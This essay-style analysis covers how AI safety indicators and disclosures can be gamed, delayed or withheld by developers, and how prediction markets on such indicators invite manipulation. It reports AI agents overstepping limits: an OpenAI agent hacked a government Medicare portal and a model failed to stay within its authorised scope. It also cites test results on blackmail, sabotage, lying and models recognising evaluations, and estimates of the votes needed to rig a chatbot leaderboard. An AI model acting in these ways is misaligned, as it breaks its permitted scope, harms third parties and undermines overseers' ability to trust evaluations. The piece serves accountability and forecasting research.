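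A constant delay between internal use and public release does limited damage to an indicator based on public models. If an ability doubles every four months and the developer releases each model six months after first using it internally, the best public model has about 35% of the ability of the best internal one. But both improve at the same rate, and a forecaster who knows the delay can correct for it.

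The trend itself becomes misleading if the delay before release grows. If the delay lengthens from one month to six over a year in which internal models become eight times as capable, public models improve only about 3.4 times. Developers would produce this pattern if they took more care with more dangerous models. People who track released models would see progress slow just as the safety problems inside companies grew.

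The attack on Hugging Face shows that internal models can do harm outside the company. OpenAI's framework covers agents that it deploys only internally if they are a substantial advance. But its promise to publish test results applies to "major deployments", so outsiders may not learn what level an internal model has reached.

### Training-compute thresholds

Laws also set thresholds for training computation, which take much less judgement to apply. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, unless its developer can show otherwise. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

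A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^25 calculations, just under California's threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. A developer could easily leave those tokens out to avoid the law and still have a model that is almost as capable.

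If developers keep models under a compute threshold on purpose, models should cluster just below it. Economists look for this kind of bunching in tax records, where people have reason to report incomes just under the point where a higher rate begins. Economists have millions of taxpayers to study, but only a handful of models may be close to a compute threshold at any time.

Suppose that a model near the line would normally be as likely to fall above it as below, but developers move half of the models that would have landed just above to just below. A model near the line then has a 75% chance of being below it. The table shows how many models would have to be below the line for a count that high to have less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, and how often a researcher using this test would detect the gaming.

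| Models near the line | Number that must be below it | Chance of detecting the gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
| 40 | 26 | 95% |

With six models, the test would miss gaming this heavy more than four times out of five, so a regulator could learn very little from a finding of no bunching.

In practice, the problem is worse because outsiders usually have to estimate the training compute. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 calculations is above or below the threshold. Models can also bunch just below a threshold for innocent reasons. Developers may have similar budgets and chips, and as training runs grow, many models will approach a new threshold before any pass it.

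Even accurate compute figures are only loosely related to danger. Better methods can produce the same ability with less training compute, and a model can do more when it has more computing power while answering, but that extra power does not count towards either threshold. A compute threshold is useful for deciding which developers should have to run tests, but it is a poor substitute for the test results.

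### Telling gaming from ambiguity and learning

Several of these decisions suited the company that made them. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading of an unclear clause, and Anthropic relaxed a security rule days before it took effect for a new model. Both decisions can look like deliberate gaming.

The precautionary ratings are evidence against a simple version of this view. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted extra duties for models that they had not shown to be over the threshold. OpenAI could have used Irregular's mixed results to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High. In August, it also delayed training and estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did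 not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These examples are not equally strong evidence. The August measures followed an attack that had drawn governments' attention, so OpenAI had strong reasons to appear careful. No such emergency prompted the ratings of Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but a high rating also advertises a powerful model. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to explain as gaming, because the company lost a product. But that decision would still have kept a question about released models at "No", just as deliberate concealment would.

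Developers seem to accept the duties they have prepared for and to find reasons against the others, and this less sinister explanation fits most of the record. OpenAI had spent months on safeguards against misuse before it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, but it had not finished its work on misaligned models inside the company. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready when it announced the level. Staff who sincerely try to apply a policy can produce this pattern if they look harder for ambiguity in a rule that would delay a release than in one they already meet. The declared level then partly measures how ready the safeguards are, which affects people who rely on it in much the same way as gaming would.

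The direction of policy changes could help separate the explanations. If developers were only learning, they should tighten rules about as often as experience shows the rules to be too weak, and some changes should put them at a disadvantage. The changes discussed here include OpenAI's stricter security in August and several that loosened a requirement. However, critics brought most of the loosened requirements to public attention, and nobody has compared them with a full list of changes. In a single case, the order of events is more informative than the direction of the change. A company that clarifies a rule before testing its next model cannot know which reading will suit it, but OpenAI published its clarification together with the model it applied to.

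Laws such as SB 53 make this wording matter more. They can make a developer keep its promises, but because the developer writes those promises, they also give it a reason to promise less or leave itself more discretion. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This division might protect ambitious voluntary commitments from lawyers who would otherwise want to delete them, but it might also move the most demanding commitments to the document that is harder to enforce.

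## Withholding, delaying and changing what is reported

A developer that dislikes a test result can leave it out of the system card, publish it late, or use a different test for the next model. Economic theory gives a reason to expect none of this to help. Suppose that every developer runs the same safety test, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 with higher being better, and that publishing a true score costs nothing. If every developer stayed silent, the public would value each at the average, 50. Those with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing. The public would value the rest at 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until almost nobody was silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (co-author of the multitask paper) each published a version of this argument in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the argument, which is usually called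 unravelling.

The argument fails if the public cannot tell whether a silent developer has anything to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's price but not its future earnings. In his model, shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

In the AI example, let q be the probability, in the public's view, that a developer never ran the test. Developers who score below some cut-off c stay silent. The silent group then contains untested developers, who would score 50 on average, and tested ones, who average c/2. A developer that scores exactly c must gain nothing by publishing, so c equals the average of the whole silent group:

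c = [50q + (1 − q)(c/100)(c/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(c/100)]

The solution is c = 100·√q/(1 + √q).

| q | Cut-off | Developers who are silent | Silent developers who are hiding a score | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33 | 50% | 50% | 67 |
| 0.04 | 17 | 20% | 80% | 58 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 10% | 90% | 55 |
| 0 | 0 | None | None | 50 |

Even slight doubt about why a developer is silent lets many developers withhold bad scores. When q is 0.04, a fifth of developers publish no score, and four out of five of those have a bad one. If q then rose to 0.25, the average published score would rise from 58 to 67 without any change in the models.

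The public in this model is also unusually careful. If it ignored missing results and assumed that silent developers were average, every developer with a score below 50 would stay silent, whatever the value of q. The model also assumes that everyone prefers a high score. On a hacking test, a high score may attract customers but alarm regulators, so a developer that doesn't know which will matter more may prefer to publish nothing.

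### A good reason to withhold a result

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) omits the full results of the agentic misalignment suite, which by then covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explains that in all three scenarios the model often remarked that it was being tested. The suite consists of many variants of these scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the variants as tests too, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

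That is a sound scientific reason. Anthropic treated the suite as a one-sided test, in which a bad result would be a warning but a good one would give little assurance. It described the model's behaviour as "almost perfect", with a handful of bad cases that might have come from misunderstanding the scenario. Readers knew that Anthropic had run the test and roughly what it had found, so they had little reason to assume the worst.

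The omission still left a gap in a public series. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues wrote that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved "a perfect score" on the evaluation and never resorted to blackmail, whereas Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. Their run of perfect scores began with the Haiku 4.5 result, which Anthropic had considered too unreliable to publish. A perfect score also conflicts with the handful of bad cases, unless those cases came from the other two scenarios or the team later used a different version of the suite. Readers cannot check either explanation without the counts.

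Anthropic could have published the counts with a warning, but people might have quoted them without it. It had taken that risk about two weeks earlier in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, although that model also tended to remark on tests.

### Tests that change between models

Dropping a whole category of tests has a larger effect, because readers may not notice that anything is missing. In 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* in July. Few of the behavioural results in the system card have a counterpart in the model card.

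| Test | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage against the user | 14% | Not reported |
| Sabotage against xAI | 4% | Not reported |
| Remarks about being tested | 9% | Not reported |
| Manipulating another model into saying a codeword | 8% | Not reported |
| Carrying out harmful tasks with tools | 30% | Not reported |
| Falling for instructions planted by an attacker | 33% | Not reported |
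| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 27% | 0.67%, with new grading |
| Bias on contentious issues | Not reported | 20.4% |
| Failing to refuse or redirect self-harm requests | Not reported | 0.5% |

The missing results include some of the worst in the April card and some that looked good. In April xAI had called the codeword test "particularly simple", which is a fair reason to retire it, and the bias rate it added in July is unflattering. It also wrote that the main purpose of the July card was to describe what the model can do. The pattern therefore does not show that xAI selected the tests to hide bad news. But nobody outside the company can tell from the two cards whether sabotage became more or less common.

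The MASK test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. For Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. The new rule may well be better, but it means that the apparent fall from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 reflects a change in grading as well as a change of model. At a rate of 27%, Grok 4.20 would have lied on about 270 of 1,000 questions. If all but seven of those lies were obvious role-play, the new rule could account for the whole fall. Regrading Grok 4.20's answers by the new rule would show how much of the improvement was real, but the July card doesn't include that result.

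### Late system cards

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and claimed it beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", but published no safety information with it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April. The card was six pages long, and a fuller report followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

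Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise made at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had said in the April card that its policy was to publish one detailed report for each family of models, after general release. Google may have followed this policy exactly, but under it the public could use the model for about three months before the detailed report appeared.

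Google had already said that the tests were complete, so readers knew that results existed. According to the unravelling argument, they should have assumed the worst until mid-April. But the delay may only reflect the time it takes to write a report and get it approved. It matters in either case, because customers and journalists form their first opinion of a model at launch, when they have the capability scores but not the safety results.

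Other developers also delayed or withheld cards that year. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card, although Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally. xAI must have published one later, since the Grok 4.20 card reuses a test from the Grok 4 card.

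Whether a card is late also depends on how release is defined. When xAI published the Grok 4.20 card on 7 April 2026, the model was already available in its own apps, but Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April as the date of general availability there. So the card was late for people who used the apps and a week early for Google's cloud customers. The British lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which would remove most of this ambiguity.

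### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have measured this kind of openness since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index checks 100 indicators, each a piece of information a company could disclose about its main model. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, in which the lowest of ten companies scored 12. The average reached 58 in 2024, partly because being measured led companies to give the researchers previously unpublished information, covering about 17 indicators per company.

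The average then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December. Companies disclosed least about their training data and training compute. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with scores of about 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest.

The fall of 18 points probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and it added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If three newcomers had each scored 15 and ten other companies had stayed at 58, the average would have fallen to 48 without any company becoming more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic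 and xAI, and may have missed information the companies could have supplied.

The addition of new companies cannot explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, although the new indicators might explain part of it. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. If the public assumed the worst of silent companies, there would be a strong industry-wide incentive to disclose, and scores of 15 would be hard to explain.

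### More harm or more candour

The number of publicly known AI incidents depends on how many occur, how many of those someone discovers, and how many of the discovered ones become public. Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year, and developers discover 20% of them and report half of those. The public hears of 10. The next year 50 occur, but developers discover 80% and report 90% of those. The public now hears of 36, more than three times as many as the year before, although half as many incidents occurred.

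A break-in at an Australian government website shows how heavily incident reporting depends on discovery. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents presented to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
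|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Even the first date caused confusion, since KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Albanese gave it as 18 July. A count of incidents by date would put this one in June, August or September, depending on whether it used the date of the event, its discovery or its publication. The government also caused some of the last delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

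OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might never have been discovered if the company had not sent the email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day on the search. Anthropic told the hearing that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better, or its search may have been less thorough, and readers cannot tell which from the two companies' totals.

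Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and accepted that it should have warned people sooner. The delay of almost a month is hard to defend, since the first email could have said that the investigation was unfinished. But Australia was also considering whether the break-in itself was a crime. Penalties for late notice encourage companies to report quickly, but penalizing a company for an incident that only it could have found also gives it a reason not to look, because a company that never reviews its records can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. Lighter penalties for incidents that a company finds and promptly reports, or a duty to search, would reduce this problem.

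Readers could interpret a count better if developers also published how many runs they had reviewed. A rise from 10 incidents in a million runs to 40 in ten million would then suggest a falling rate, provided the two sets of runs were similar.

### How a question treats missing results

People who write forecasting questions have to decide in advance what happens if the result never appears. They can resolve the question No, annul it (so that neither side wins), or presume the worse result. In that case, the Manifold question on Anthropic's ASL-4 announcement resolves No, and the one on OpenAI-Proof Q&A is annulled.

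Suppose there are 100 questions on whether a developer will report a misbehaviour rate above 5%, and that the true test result is above 5% in 30 of them. Developers publish half of these 30 bad results. They publish 80% of the 70 good ones, withholding the rest for innocent reasons. That leaves 15 bad results and 14 good ones unpublished.

| Rule for a missing result | Yes | No | Annulled | Yes, as a share of resolved questions |
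|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve No | 15 | 85 | 0 | 15% |
| Annul | 15 | 56 | 29 | 21% |
| Presume the worse result | 44 | 56 | 0 | 44% |

None of the rules gives the correct 30%. The first two also reward developers for withholding more bad results. If developers published none, the share of Yes would fall to zero under both rules but remain 44% under the third.

Presuming the worse result when a result is missing pushes developers to disclose, as in the unravelling argument, but it is unfair to those with a good reason for not reporting. Under this rule, a question on whether Haiku 4.5 had a blackmail rate above 5% would have resolved Yes, which is almost certainly false. The rule also gives developers a reason to publish a hasty or worthless test to avoid the presumption. It works best when the developer has promised a specific result by a specific date, with a few weeks' grace for late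 reports.

A better method is to ask forecasters separately whether the developer will publish the result and whether the result, if published, will be above 5%. In the example, good forecasters would answer 71% and 21%. Multiplying these gives 15%, the share of cases with a published result above 5%. Adding the 29% of cases with no published result gives 44%. The true share of results above 5% must lie between 15% and 44%, and the width of that range measures the uncertainty caused by unpublished results.

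### What the law can compel

The range would be narrower if the law required developers to publish more. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, written before the bill passed, describes duties to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report for each released model, but no particular standard for either. The final law requires developers to publish the report by the time they release the model. That should prevent a delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although companies may still argue about whether a limited preview counts as a release.

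SB 53 does not require a developer to repeat last year's tests or to grade them the same way. xAI (2025) states that its safety framework complies with the law, whose general wording does not seem to rule out the later changes between xAI's two Grok model cards.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered a break-in that exposed no personal information.

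The EU AI Act goes further in one respect by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them. Developers must also keep the results available to regulators and report serious incidents without undue delay. But most of this information goes to officials, so it may improve regulators' decisions without giving journalists or forecasters better data.

Such duties have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

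Dye's model suggests a narrower duty that might achieve more. If developers had to publish a list of every safety test they ran on an AI model, without the scores, the public would know when a result was missing. In Dye's model, q would then fall to zero and developers would have a reason to publish the scores themselves. A developer could respond by running fewer tests, so the law would also need to require some tests.

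American courts may limit what any such law can require. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which xAI argues that requiring it to publish summaries of its training data violates the US Constitution by exposing trade secrets and compelling speech. A company could make the same arguments against a duty to list its tests, although test names reveal less about how it builds a model than a description of its training data does.

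## Prediction markets: traders who can affect the outcome, and questions chosen for trading

Most of the pressure on indicators described so far comes from AI developers. Once a prediction market uses an indicator to settle bets, anyone with an account may also have a reason to influence it, including people who have no interest in AI.

Traders on sites such as Polymarket buy and sell shares in the answers to Yes/No questions. A Yes share pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, and a No share does the opposite. When traders think an event has a 20% chance, a Yes share costs about 20 cents, as Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* explains. The public can therefore read the price as a forecast.

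### The profit from forcing a result

Suppose Yes shares cost $0.10. A trader who buys 100,000 of them pays $10,000 and receives $100,000 if the answer is Yes, for a profit of $90,000. Forcing a Yes is then profitable if it costs less than $90,000. If the attempt would work only half the time, the shares are worth $50,000 on average, which leaves $40,000 to cover the attempt after subtracting the $10,000 paid for them.

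A trader could rarely buy that many shares at that price, because each purchase uses up the cheapest offers. Suppose the price rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares bought. A trader who starts buying at 10 cents and stops at $1 would buy 90,000 shares at an average of 55 cents, and would make $40,500 by forcing a Yes. The most a trader can make is proportional to the market's depth, which is the number of shares others will sell for each one-cent rise in price.

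| Shares on sale for each one-cent rise | Highest profit from forcing a Yes, starting at $0.10 |
|---|---|
| 20 | $810 |
| 1,000 | $40,500 |
| 10,000 | $405,000 |

A small market is hardly worth manipulating, but it also gives honest traders little reward for research. A platform that attracts more money to improve its forecasts also raises the profit from forcing a result. Market size limits that profit only loosely, since a patient trader can buy a little each day as new sellers arrive.

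### The Paris thermometer

The clearest suspected case of outcome manipulation involves Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Polymarket settled them using one station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the station recorded a rise of four degrees in 12 minutes and then a quick fall, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). On 15 April, the recorded temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C before it jumped to 21.9°C, again in 12 minutes. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that humidity plunged at about the same time.

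One trader staked $119 on the second day and made $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). If the trader bought shares and held them, they bought about 21,500 at just over half a cent each. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) puts one user's first-day winnings at $14,000, while Clubic gives $16,500.

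Reports also differ on what the second bet was. Kennedy and her co-authors describe a bet on 22°C, but Insurance Journal describes a bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest reading. A bet against 18°C is easier to force, because any higher reading wins.

The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than double the usual volume for each day. Journalists traced winnings equal to less than 3% of that total. Even when total volume is large, a trader evidently may not be able to buy many shares at half a cent.

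There is good evidence that something interfered with the thermometer. An analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, cited by Michigan Public, found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings on one of our instruments", quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). The station stood beside a public road behind a barrier one metre high, and no camera covered it.

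Who did it, and how, is less certain. The hairdryer story began as speculation on internet forums. The winning trader might have been lucky, since a half-cent bet should win about once in 180 attempts and many people make such bets. Luck looks less likely because the stake was 20 times the trader's usual one, according to Bubblemaps. The trader also deleted the account after meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause, though an innocent person facing public accusations might do the same.

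The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). By then it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, an order the company is contesting, according to Boursorama's *Polymarket conteste son interdiction en France* (2026). ANJ also noted that the sites open to French users did not check users' identities. Without identity checks, a market cannot exclude traders who can affect the result.

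On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a thermometer at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. It still relied on a single reading, so the same weakness remained at the new site. Engadget found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Polymarket's rival Kalshi has since agreed to use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets.

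Gamblers have tampered with weather data before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, by the historian Jamie Pietruska, recounts that speculators in the 1870s blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers offered American weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures, and in St. Louis they altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspapers. The Weather Bureau asked editors to reject any report with erasures.

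Other people who rely on the thermometer can suffer far more than the bettors. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's readings for take-offs and landings, and insurers use them to decide when some policies pay out. A trader who makes $21,000 has no reason to consider the harm to these other users.

### Betting on the AI leaderboard

Traders also bet on AI indicators. In one popular series of markets, they predict which company or model will lead Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes, on a given date. In June 2026, traders had exchanged almost $2 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's rules and trades.

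Other contracts concerned the score at which Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would first appear on the leaderboard. Struct lists four:

| Debut score of at least | Leading answer and its price | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1520 | Yes, 100% | $117,000 |
| 1530 | Yes, 100% | $120,000 |
| 1540 | No, 100% | $189,000 |
| 1550 | No, 100% | $74,900 |

Those prices imply a debut score between 1530 and 1540. The thresholds are only 10 points apart, and luck alone can change a score by that much. The developer can also affect a debut score more than a later one, because it can test private variants and choose which to publish.

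Voters can also affect the result, and two groups of researchers have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues (2025) used a record of about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could improve a model's rank. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated roughly a thousand in an offline simulation, and worked with the leaderboard's operators on defences. The number needed on the live site depends on those defences and on how close the leading models are. Neither estimate is evidence that a bettor has rigged the ranking.

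Both figures are still small compared with the total number of votes, and a close race is the easiest to change and the most attractive to bet on. When one model leads by 50 points, almost everyone expects it to win, so betting on it earns little. Shares in the trailing models are cheap, but those models would need many more votes to take the lead.

### Knowing the answer and changing it

An employee who knows a launch date can bet on it without affecting it. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

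OpenAI later dismissed an employee who, according to an internal message that WIRED obtained, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces the message. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders cannot connect the dismissal to any particular bet.

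The same report cites the data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions on OpenAI events since March 2023 as suspicious. The positions were held in 60 wallets (accounts on the public ledger that Polymarket uses). In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. A leak could explain those bets, but so could one outsider using 13 wallets or traders copying one another. It would also help to know how many new wallets bet large sums on wrong launch dates, because a search that starts from winning bets will find winners who look suspicious even among honest traders.

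*Prediction Market Odds* (Frances, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the Anti-Corruption Data Collective of more than 400,000 settled Polymarket markets. Bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced below 35% paid out 14% of the time across the platform, but 52% of the time in markets on military and defence events. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The analysis does not establish a similar gap for AI.

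There have been few prosecutions. US authorities charged the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo with fraud and money laundering over about $1.2 million in winnings, according to Cryptoast's *Un ingénieur de Google arrêté pour avoir utilisé sa position*. They allege that he used an internal tool to see the year's top searches before Google published them. They have also charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, over bets on the removal of Venezuela's president. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, a judge let his case go ahead but did not decide whether the contracts are "swaps". Prosecutors must prove that they are for the commodities-fraud charge, and part of the test is whether the event has a potential economic consequence. Such a consequence would probably be easier to show for the launch of a commercial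 AI model.

Trading on inside knowledge can be wrong and still make the price more accurate. Suppose a contract on a launch this week trades at 30 cents, and employees who know the date buy until it reaches 80. They have broken their employer's rules and taken money from less informed traders, but the price is now a better forecast. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended the site on these grounds, saying it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). But ordinary traders may leave if they expect to lose to insiders, and there would then be less money to attract anyone else with information.

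Changing the outcome has no such benefit, since heating a thermometer doesn't improve anyone's weather forecast. The two kinds of conduct can overlap, because people who know a company's plans often have some influence over them. An engineer who holds No shares on a launch by Friday could delay it by finding one more bug to fix. The same engineer could also delay a safety report or the declaration of a capability threshold. A single day could decide an end-of-month contract, as it would have with Astra's Critical rating, although nothing suggests that a bet influenced that date.

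### A defence of manipulators, and its limits

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue in their 2009 paper *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that people who try to distort a market can make it more accurate. They consider a trader who wants the price itself to be high or low, perhaps to influence whoever reads it. The other traders know that such a person may be present but are unsure which price he wants.

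A manipulator has to buy shares for more than they are worth, or sell them for less, so someone who knows their real value can profit at his expense. Suppose estimating how likely a developer is to report a dangerous result costs $2,000 in research, and a trader could earn only $1,500 from the estimate, so nobody does the research. If a manipulator will lose another $1,000 to whoever does it, the research becomes profitable, and the price may end up more accurate than it was without him.

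In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price, because other traders expect it and allow for it. More uncertainty about his target can improve accuracy on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable. The result depends on traders who can discover the truth and have the money to act on it, so it is more reassuring for a busy market than for a question that ten people have answered.

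Even where the argument works, it applies only to prices. The Paris market had given the winning outcome less than a 1% chance, which seems to have been an accurate forecast of the weather. Traders who had studied the weather most carefully would have been the most willing to sell shares in that outcome at half a cent, and they lost to someone who may have changed the reading. More research by honest traders would have lowered the price of the winning shares further.

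Traders can learn to expect tampering. If the natural chance of a high reading is 1% and there is a 5% chance that someone will heat the sensor, a good price is about 6 cents. That price is an accurate forecast of the indicator, but most of it reflects the chance of fraud, and a reader who wants to know how warm Paris will be has to subtract that part.

### Paying forecasters not to do harm

The sponsor of a forecast can try to remove traders' incentive to cause harm, instead of relying on other traders to limit it. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), by Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo, studies how a sponsor can reward honest forecasts without ever making it profitable to bring about an outcome the sponsor dislikes. In one example, a company runs an internal market on whether a product will be ready on time, and an employee who bets that it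 will be late has a reason to sabotage the work.

A simple example uses a scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters according to how close their forecasts were to the outcome. Suppose a sponsor hopes for a year without a serious AI incident and asks each forecaster for the probability p of such a year. The sponsor pays $100 × (1 − error²), where the error is 1 − p if the year passes safely and p if it doesn't. Forecasters get the highest expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. But a forecaster who said 10% would get $19 after a safe year and $99 after an incident, and could therefore earn $80 more by causing one.

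The sponsor can fix this by adding $100 to everyone's payment if the year is safe. The pessimist then gets $119 after a safe year and still gets $99 after an incident. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who forecasts a safe year with probability p now gets $200 × p more after a safe year than after an incident, so no forecaster is paid more if an incident happens.

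The bonus is expensive because any of the forecasters might be able to cause an incident, so all of them must be offered it. With 500 forecasters, a safe year costs the sponsor an extra $50,000. An ordinary prediction market can avoid most of this expense because the traders' winnings come largely from one another. Shi and his co-authors prove that, with n participants, a mechanism that never rewards undesirable actions costs the sponsor, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one without that guarantee.

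Restricting who takes part or keeping the stakes low would be cheaper. If only 20 of the 500 forecasters could plausibly cause an incident, the sponsor could exclude them and pay no bonus. But some of those 20 probably work at AI companies and know the most about the risk. Forecasting sites that don't pay out money also avoid much of the danger, although people may still care about their reputations there.

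### When the forecast triggers a policy

Another problem arises when someone acts on the forecast. Suppose a regulator will require extra safeguards for an AI model if a market puts the chance of a serious incident above 20%. The chance is 30% without the safeguards and 5% with them.

| Price of a Yes share | Regulator's response | Actual chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 cents | Requires safeguards | 5% |
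| 20 cents or less | Does nothing | 30% |

No price in this table matches the chance of an incident that results from it. At 30 cents the regulator acts and the shares are worth 5 cents, while at 5 cents it does nothing and they are worth 30. Traders may well stop buying at 20 cents, because pushing the price higher would prompt the regulator to act and leave them with shares worth 5 cents. The regulator then never acts, even though the 30% chance of an incident is above the level at which it meant to step in.

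A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards now has a reason to trade, because it gains from a low price whether or not there is an incident. At the same depth as before, 1,000 shares for each cent, the developer would have to buy 11,000 No shares to push the price from 30 to 19 cents, and would lose about $600 on average. Delaying a major model would cost it far more. Hanson and Oprea's defence also fails where the regulator most needs it, because informed traders can profitably raise the price from 19 to 20 cents, but if they correct it further they trigger the safeguards and lose money on their own shares.

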